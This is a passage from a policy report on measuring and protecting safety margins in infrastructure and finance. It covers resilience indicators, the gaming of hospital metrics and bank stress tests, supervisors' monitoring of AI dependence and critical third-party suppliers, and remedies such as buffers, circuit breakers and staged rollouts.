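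| Recovery time | Time to return to normal after a small fault | Related statistical signals worked in some drone tests but failed in beehives |
| Use of reserves | Times a reserve fell below half | Calculation only |
| Near misses | Events that crossed a fixed safety line | A descriptive model and case reports |
| Manual overrides | Times staff replaced the software's decision | Proposed |
| Postponed maintenance | Months of overdue work | Proposed |
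| Shared dependence | Parties that rely on one supplier or model | Simulations, but counting supplier countries didn't help French firms |

Time at limits has the best support, but operators need to count the days, because a yearly average hides the fullest ones.

If a reserve rarely runs out, counting how often it runs low is useful. Suppose a firm keeps a buffer of 60 seals, and weekly demand has a standard deviation of 20. The buffer runs out about once in 14 years, but falls below half in three or four weeks of a typical year. If the standard deviation rises to 30, the buffer falls below half in about eight weeks a year. Even then, a firm that recorded only shortages would see none in about three years out of ten.

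Near misses are harder to interpret because their definition can change. Cook and Rasmussen describe *marginal creep*, in which an organisation crosses its own safety limit, nothing bad happens, and the crossing gradually becomes normal. In one of their examples, staff routinely began operations before an intensive care bed was free. When no bed became free for one patient, they had to stop after giving the anaesthetic. If a hospital reports starting without a free bed as a near miss in its first year and as routine in its third, its count of near misses will fall while its margin shrinks, so the count is only useful if the definition stays fixed.

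A rise or fall in overrides can have more than one cause. A dispatcher who overrules scheduling software twice as often may be making up for a plan with no slack, or may have learned where the software goes wrong. If overrides fall, the software may have improved, or staff may have stopped checking it. Recording a reason with each override would help to tell these causes apart.

A maintenance backlog is easier to express as time. A team that finishes 40 jobs a month and has 200 overdue is five months behind. A manager can clear this backlog without repairing anything by lengthening the official interval between inspections, so the record should keep both the old and new intervals.

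When customers share a backup supplier, a useful measure is how much of the backup others are also counting on. If a spare factory can make 100 parts a day and has promised 60 a day to each of five customers, it can fully supply only one of them, though each customer's own records would show a sound backup.

Published rankings of resilience indicators don't necessarily show which ones predict failure. Aghazadeh Ardebili, Boscolo and colleagues (2025), in *Resilience in Cyber-Physical Infrastructures*, asked 12 experts to help rank indicators for infrastructure that uses AI. The criteria were cost, automation, data quality, ease of use and level of detail, so the ranking is a guide to which indicators are practical. Several of the top ones, such as lost function and the lowest performance after a disturbance, can be measured only after something has gone wrong.

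### When an indicator becomes a target

Staff in a full hospital have reasons to hide its remaining slack. Cook and Rasmussen describe how staff can raise nurses' workload scores by overstating how ill patients are, and how a unit can report free beds as still "being cleaned". A doctor may keep a patient in intensive care longer than necessary to hold the bed for the next operation. Each practice protects one unit, but together they keep the hospital full. In the case with the late relative, the hospital stayed full for about five weeks even though managers had created a post to control beds centrally.

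Banks may have similar reasons to adjust what a test measures. In October 2025, the Fed proposed to publish its stress test models and invite comments on them every year. Barr, the only governor to vote against the proposal, expected banks to move into assets whose risks the published models understate. Suppose the Fed's model predicts a 4% loss on some type of loan in a recession, while a bank's own analysts expect 7%. If the bank has 100 billion dollars in such loans, it has to prepare for a loss of 4 billion, but would probably lose 7 billion in a recession.

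Barr also expected "window dressing", in which a bank looks safer for the test than it is the rest of the time, and hedges that banks could not maintain in a real crisis. He thought that if the test became predictable, banks would cut the extra capital they hold above the requirement. They might also rely on the Fed's models instead of their own, which would leave them all with the same blind spots.

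Critics of the tests also have a case. ABA Banking Journal (2025), published by a bankers' association that had sued the Fed over the tests, quotes Michelle Bowman, the Fed's head of supervision. She objected to the tests' "limited transparency", large year-to-year changes in results, and the lack of any meaningful appeal. A bank that can't see why its requirement has jumped can't tell whether it has become riskier or the model has changed.

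The Fed adopted its stress test reforms by six votes to one on 30 September 2026, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. According to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, a Brazilian news report, the Fed expects them to halve the yearly swings in requirements without much effect on the total. From 2028 it will average each bank's last two results, which reduces noise but delays the response to a real increase in risk. If a bank's result rises from 3% to 5% and stays there, its requirement will be 4% in the first year instead of 5%.

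Barr's warnings are still predictions, since banks will first face the new models in 2027. He complained that the Fed accepted in its proposal that gaming would increase but didn't estimate by how much. He did say that three of the new models would have raised projected capital in the 2024 or 2025 tests by about $115 billion. The Fed argued that a change to its revenue model would largely offset this, but he doubted the offset would last.

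Opening the test to public comment also delayed new buffers, because the Fed kept banks' existing ones in place until 2027 so that it could consider the comments first. Barr (2026) objected in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* that this froze the buffers at outdated levels when the 2026 test could have updated them.

Some test designs leave less room for gaming. In the ECB's reverse test, every bank had to report a loss of at least 3 points, so none could look good by reporting a small one. Banks could still exaggerate how well their rescue plans would work. The ECB intends to follow up on weaknesses with individual banks. The Fed will now test banks with large trading businesses against two market shocks and count the worse result, which makes it harder for them to do well by preparing for just one.

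Practising with the real reserve is a remedy with a better record. Making a data centre carry another one's users tests whether its spare capacity is real, and because Facebook varies the test hours, engineers can't prepare only for quiet periods. The early tests took more than ten hours for a single service. Later, with hundreds of services, Facebook could move all user traffic out of any data centre in less than 40 minutes, and it had used the same software in more than 100 real outages. These are the company's own figures, and the software improved along with the practice, so they don't show how much each contributed.

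Hospitals can't rehearse with real patients in the same way, but they can share patients with each other. The benefit the German study expected from pooling depends on each hospital reporting its free beds honestly, and staff who expect to need a bed tomorrow have a reason to report fewer than they have.

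## Who can see the margin of a whole system, and who can act on a warning?

Suppose ten banks use AI to screen payments for fraud. Five suppliers each serve two of the banks, and every bank keeps enough staff to check payments by hand for one day. Four of the suppliers run their software in the same cloud region. If that region fails for two days, eight banks will all lose their manual backup after the first day.

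Nobody in the chain has a record that shows this. Each bank lists a supplier that serves only one other bank. Each supplier knows its own two customers, and the cloud company knows four suppliers but not which banks rely on them. A test at any one bank would correctly find a one-day buffer. To find the shared weakness, someone has to collect the banks' and suppliers' lists and combine them. No bank will pay for that alone because most of the benefit would go to others, which is also why the seal maker held too little stock.

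Financial supervisors have gone furthest in trying to see the margin of a whole system. They can already require banks to answer questions, and they learned from the 2008 crisis that losses travel through links no single bank can see.

### What financial supervisors can see

The most detailed plan for tracking AI in finance is *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities. In early 2025 the FSB asked its members how they monitor AI and received 28 replies, from 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most respondents collected data on how much firms use AI, but fewer than half did so every year, and none did so more often.

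The FSB then listed indicators that authorities could collect. The last column of the table is an assessment of what each would leave out.

| Question | Proposed indicator | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI services are critical? | Registers compiled from what firms report | Services that each firm rates as minor but many firms share |
| How concentrated is supply? | Number of critical services that rest on one supplier or closely connected ones | Shared suppliers further down the chain, unless firms ask about them |
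| How fast could firms switch? | Estimates of the cost and time of switching | Whether the alternative has room for everyone at once |
| Might firms trade alike? | Number of firms using each common model or data source | Whether the same model leads to the same trades |

Britain has some of the best data. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), outside suppliers had built 33% of the AI applications in financial firms, up from 17% two years earlier. The three most commonly named suppliers of AI models accounted for 44% of the names that firms gave, up from 18%. The trend is clear, but these figures are of little use for measuring the margin, because a supplier of email assistants counts as much as one whose model approves loans. Firms rated only about 16% of the applications from outside suppliers as highly important to their business, but a firm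 can't judge how much a service matters to everyone else.

Supervisors also struggle to compare the answers, because some banks report a model they bought and adapted as the supplier's and others report it as their own. Many surveys are voluntary, so firms with awkward answers can decline to take part. The surveys generally leave out the AI suppliers, who know most about their own dependencies but are often outside financial supervisors' remit.

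Similar trading behaviour is harder still to track. The Financial Stability Board acknowledges that no direct measure exists of how trading models affect one another, so all its indicators here are proxies. It also found little evidence so far that AI makes markets move together. One study it cites found links between ChatGPT outages and trading volume, the size of price swings and the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests that many traders rely on ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT makes them trade in the same direction, which is what matters for a cascade.

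The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) set out a plan to combine the survey with market intelligence and a forum of firms and experts. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Bank of a "wait and see" approach. Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected this in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She wrote that the evidence did not yet show firms using advanced AI in ways that threaten the whole system, though the risk could rise quickly.

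Firms' use of AI agents may already be changing faster than the two-yearly survey can track. TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) reports that 52% of financial firms in a Cambridge survey said they were using such agents. More than half of those firms were only running pilots, so this doesn't contradict Breeden. But the top three model suppliers' share more than doubled between the 2022 and 2024 rounds of the two-yearly survey, and a change that large could happen again between rounds.

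The Bank is also trying to make up for the lack of data with simulations. With foreign counterparts, it is studying when AI trading agents would start to herd, and whether giving them different goals would prevent it. Researchers can record everything in a simulation, but the results are hard to apply to real markets, because the server experiments with identical agents gave quite different results depending on the model and on whether each agent received its own random number. Breeden also agreed with the committee that stress tests should cover AI, and said the Bank was adding AI scenarios to cyber and operational tests of financial firms.

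### Powers over shared suppliers

A supervisor who sees a dependency can do little about it without the power to give the supplier orders. To address this, a 2023 British law lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a *critical third party* if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority then oversee the supplier together.

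The Treasury first used the power in July 2026, to designate the British or European arms of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The European Union has a similar regime under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, and had designated 19 suppliers by July (National Law Review, *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*).

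The British regulators can demand information from these nine companies, assess their resilience, and make and enforce rules for them. Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience* lists the main duties as resilience tests, regular self-assessments and reports of major incidents. Each supplier must also set the maximum disruption that users of each critical service could tolerate. A test can then show how far the supplier is from that limit, which is close to the definition of a margin.

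The powers apply only to those of a supplier's services that matter to the whole financial system. This keeps the burden down, but trouble may start in a part of the business that regulators don't oversee. The AWS outage of October 2025, which disrupted online services at several British banks, began with a fault in Virginia. A test confined to Amazon's European equipment would probably have missed it.

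None of the nine mainly develops AI models, although Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell access to models through their clouds. Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* reports that the Treasury Committee welcomed the first designations but said the government might need to add specific AI firms as finance comes to depend on them. Breeden's letter confirms that the law would allow this, but the Treasury expects the list to stay short.

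The regulators have not yet settled who will pay for the oversight. Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reports that they have asked for views by 19 January 2027. If the suppliers pay, they will probably pass part of the cost on to banks through higher prices. That may be fair, since the banks' customers benefit, but it also makes suppliers that regulators have checked more expensive relative to those they haven't.

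### Rules for AI in other infrastructure

Outside finance, supervisors know less. RAND's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure* describes limited visibility of where operators use AI, how much they depend on it and whether they could recover if it failed. RAND Europe is developing indicators with the UK's AI Security Institute, starting with energy and water. They cover how exposed an operator is to AI, what could make that use fragile, and how well the operator has prepared. The exposure indicators are much like the FSB's survey of use. The preparedness indicators come closer to measuring a margin, provided that someone tests the preparations and doesn't just ask about them.

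The EU's AI Act treats AI as *high-risk* when it works as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026, *Resilience Meets Autonomy*). Developers of such systems must document them, show that they are robust, monitor them after sale and report serious incidents. They must also design them so that people can oversee them, but the Act does not ban fully automatic operation.

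These duties would catch some of the problems described in this report and miss others. The Act's examples of safety components are systems that monitor water pressure and fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres. Software that forecasts demand and trims the stock of spare pumps could well fall outside the definition, because a mistake endangers nobody until the pumps run out. The reporting rule also applies only once an incident is serious. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and 15 days for most other serious incidents. A grid that nearly collapsed and recovered would not count as irreversibly disrupted, although the near miss might be the most useful thing for a supervisor to know about.

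The 2024 text of the Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as infrastructure. The original date is therefore not a reliable guide to when an operator must comply.

The United States relies mainly on voluntary guidance for AI. SC Media's opinion piece *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later* points to two non-binding documents, a risk management framework from the standards institute NIST and a Department of Homeland Security document that divides responsibilities between cloud companies, AI developers and infrastructure operators. Binding rules, such as NERC's standards for the power grid, come from regulators of particular sectors, but the dependencies between systems cross sectors.

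Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper of 3 December, emphasise that power grids, transport and communications increasingly need AI, while AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications. This mutual dependence can use up a margin. Suppose a grid operator's restoration software runs in a data centre with 24 hours of diesel, and restarting the grid after a blackout takes 30 hours with the software. The software would then go down six hours before the power was due to return. The data centre's records would accurately show a full day of backup, and the grid operator's would accurately show a tested restoration plan.

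Pendleton and colleagues urge governments and companies to act now, drawing on established practice for bringing new technology into critical systems. Their main reason is that delay makes problems harder to fix. They compare AI with the internet. Utilities began connecting their systems to it in the 1990s and still struggle with the security problems. As AI replaces staff, fewer people can step in or reverse course. Kolasky had already argued separately, in *From Code to Concrete*, for mapping and stress-testing the systems AI runs on.

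The argument about price is convincing for things that take years to rebuild, such as a crew that can run a water plant by hand. It is weaker for detailed rules about the technology, because early rules can go out of date. In June 2026 the FSB's draft guidance suggested that firms might treat AI agents as "synthetic employees", but by October the board had withdrawn the idea and warned that agents don't reason like people.

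### What to do after a warning

A supervisor or operator who learns that a margin is thin has several options, and each puts the cost on different people.

The simplest safeguard is a *minimum buffer*. After Russia cut its gas deliveries in 2022, the EU required member states to fill their gas stores to 80% by 1 November that year, and to 90% in later years. The stores were about 95% full by mid-November, and Europe got through the winter, helped by mild weather and lower consumption. Filling the stores was expensive. Germany's gas market operator bought large amounts near that summer's record prices and later sold much of the gas at a loss, and customers covered much of the loss through a levy. Because the deadline was fixed, sellers also knew when buyers would have to buy. In 2025 the EU loosened the rule to let countries meet the target at any time between 1 October and 1 December.

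Operators can't use a minimum as slack when something goes wrong if they may never go below it. Bank regulators therefore also have buffers that they can release. Britain's *countercyclical capital buffer* rises in good years and falls in bad ones, the opposite of what happened at the fund that cut its capital whenever markets were calm. Shareholders and borrowers bear the cost in the good years, with borrowers paying slightly more for loans. On 11 March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the Bank of England cut the buffer from 1% of risk-weighted assets to zero, and estimated that this would support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses.

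Lending rose, but the government began to guarantee business loans within weeks, so it is hard to say how much the release contributed. Banks in many countries were reluctant to let their capital fall towards the limits that remained, perhaps because investors might take it as a sign of weakness. There was also little to release, because the Bank had planned to double the buffer to 2% only from December 2020.

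Limits on what automated systems may do have little downside in ordinary times, apart from lost speed. In its non-binding final guidance of October 2026, the FSB asks firms to set triggers for when an AI agent must seek human approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The June draft gave the example of transactions above a certain size. A limit per transaction would not stop an agent from placing a thousand small orders, so a firm would also need a limit on the total, like the spending caps that worked in the Beer Game.

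Waiting for human approval can also use up the time available to prevent a failure. Iberia's voltage collapse took less than 90 seconds, and one weakness was that operators had to switch equipment by hand. Sharma and Pursiainen would let software act alone where a grid needs balancing within milliseconds, but require a person's approval before it restores or rearranges a service after a failure. In a wider crisis, they would have people set the goals and limits. This division is sensible, but it is based on earlier literature and standards, and nobody has yet tested it as a whole. Strict limits on AI may also mean losing some of its benefits. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the FSB's warning that firms which don't adopt AI may be less able to detect cyber threats.

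Stock exchanges have long used *circuit breakers*, which automatically stop trading when prices fall too far. This harms anyone who needs to sell during the halt. In March 2020, US markets halted four times after falls of 7%, and each time they reopened 15 minutes later without reaching the next limit, at 13%. China's circuit breakers worked much worse in January 2016. The limits were 5% and 7%, and reaching the second closed the market for the day. Once the first halt ended, investors who feared being locked in had a reason to sell quickly, and their selling pushed prices to the second limit. On 7 January the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the system after four days of use. The two markets differed in other ways, but the narrow gap between China's limits probably made the selling worse.

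*Staged roll-out* limits how many systems a bad change can reach. Google, for example, updates Autopilot one data centre at a time. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers everywhere, and by Microsoft's estimate about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which was too late for most of them. If it had first sent the update to 1% of those machines and waited two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed. It has since introduced staged releases for updates of this kind. The first group to receive an update takes on risk for the others, who have to wait longer for it. That delay matters when the update protects against a new attack.

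Finally, someone can *pay for idle capacity*. PJM, the US grid operator that lost 3,800 MW of demand in July 2026, holds auctions in which power plants promise to be available at peak times, and electricity customers pay for this through their bills. The total for the year from June 2025 was $14.7 billion, up from $2.2 billion the year before. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of this to data centres, including some not yet built. Households therefore pay for much of a margin that new users are consuming. Higher prices should eventually bring in more plants, but these take years to build, so at first most of the money goes to existing ones.

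Paying plants to promise capacity does not guarantee that they will deliver it either. During a winter storm in December 2022, almost a quarter of PJM's generating capacity was out of order at the worst point, much of it at plants that had taken the payments. PJM imposed penalties of about $1.8 billion and later reduced them by about a third in a settlement.

### Objections

All five options cost money, and the warning may be wrong. As with the drone alarms, a weak signal justifies a cheap response, such as an inspection or a drain test, more easily than a large increase in capital. Cheap steps can also make the warnings more reliable. If a crisis would cost 100, an extra buffer would halve the loss, and one warning in ten is real, the buffer saves an average of 5 per warning. If inspections rule out enough false alarms that half of the remaining warnings are real, it saves an average of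 25 for each of those.

Secrecy is a more awkward obstacle, because companies don't want competitors to learn about their suppliers, and a public map of shared weak points would help attackers. The Financial Stability Board notes that firms hesitate to disclose details in public settings, and that just over half of the supervisors who collect AI data publish totals. Confidential reports solve part of this. A regulator could tell each bank in the opening example that seven others depend on the same cloud region without naming them. But bank supervisors and energy regulators don't see the cloud contracts of firms in each other's sectors. The FSB suggests sharing more information with authorities outside finance, which would need legal permission and someone responsible for combining the reports.

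Regulation can also make firms behave alike. GFMA (2026), which represents large financial firms, told the FSB that examples of good practice should not become prescriptive rules. Its members would have to pay for such rules, but the argument is sound for another reason. If every bank must check its models with the same method, they will all share that method's blind spots, as Barr feared would happen with the Fed's stress test. If every bank must hold the same asset as a reserve, they are likely to sell it at the same time.

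Regulators can reduce this problem by specifying a result and letting firms choose how to reach it. Under British rules, each bank decides how much disruption to an important service its customers could bear, and since March 2025 it has had to show that it can stay within that limit. One bank may keep staff who can do the work by hand, and another may pay for a second supplier. Compliance is harder to check than it would be with a required ratio, and several banks may still independently choose the same second supplier. A supervisor who compares the plans can spot this and ask a few banks to choose a different one, which would usually cost much less than making every bank hold a larger buffer.
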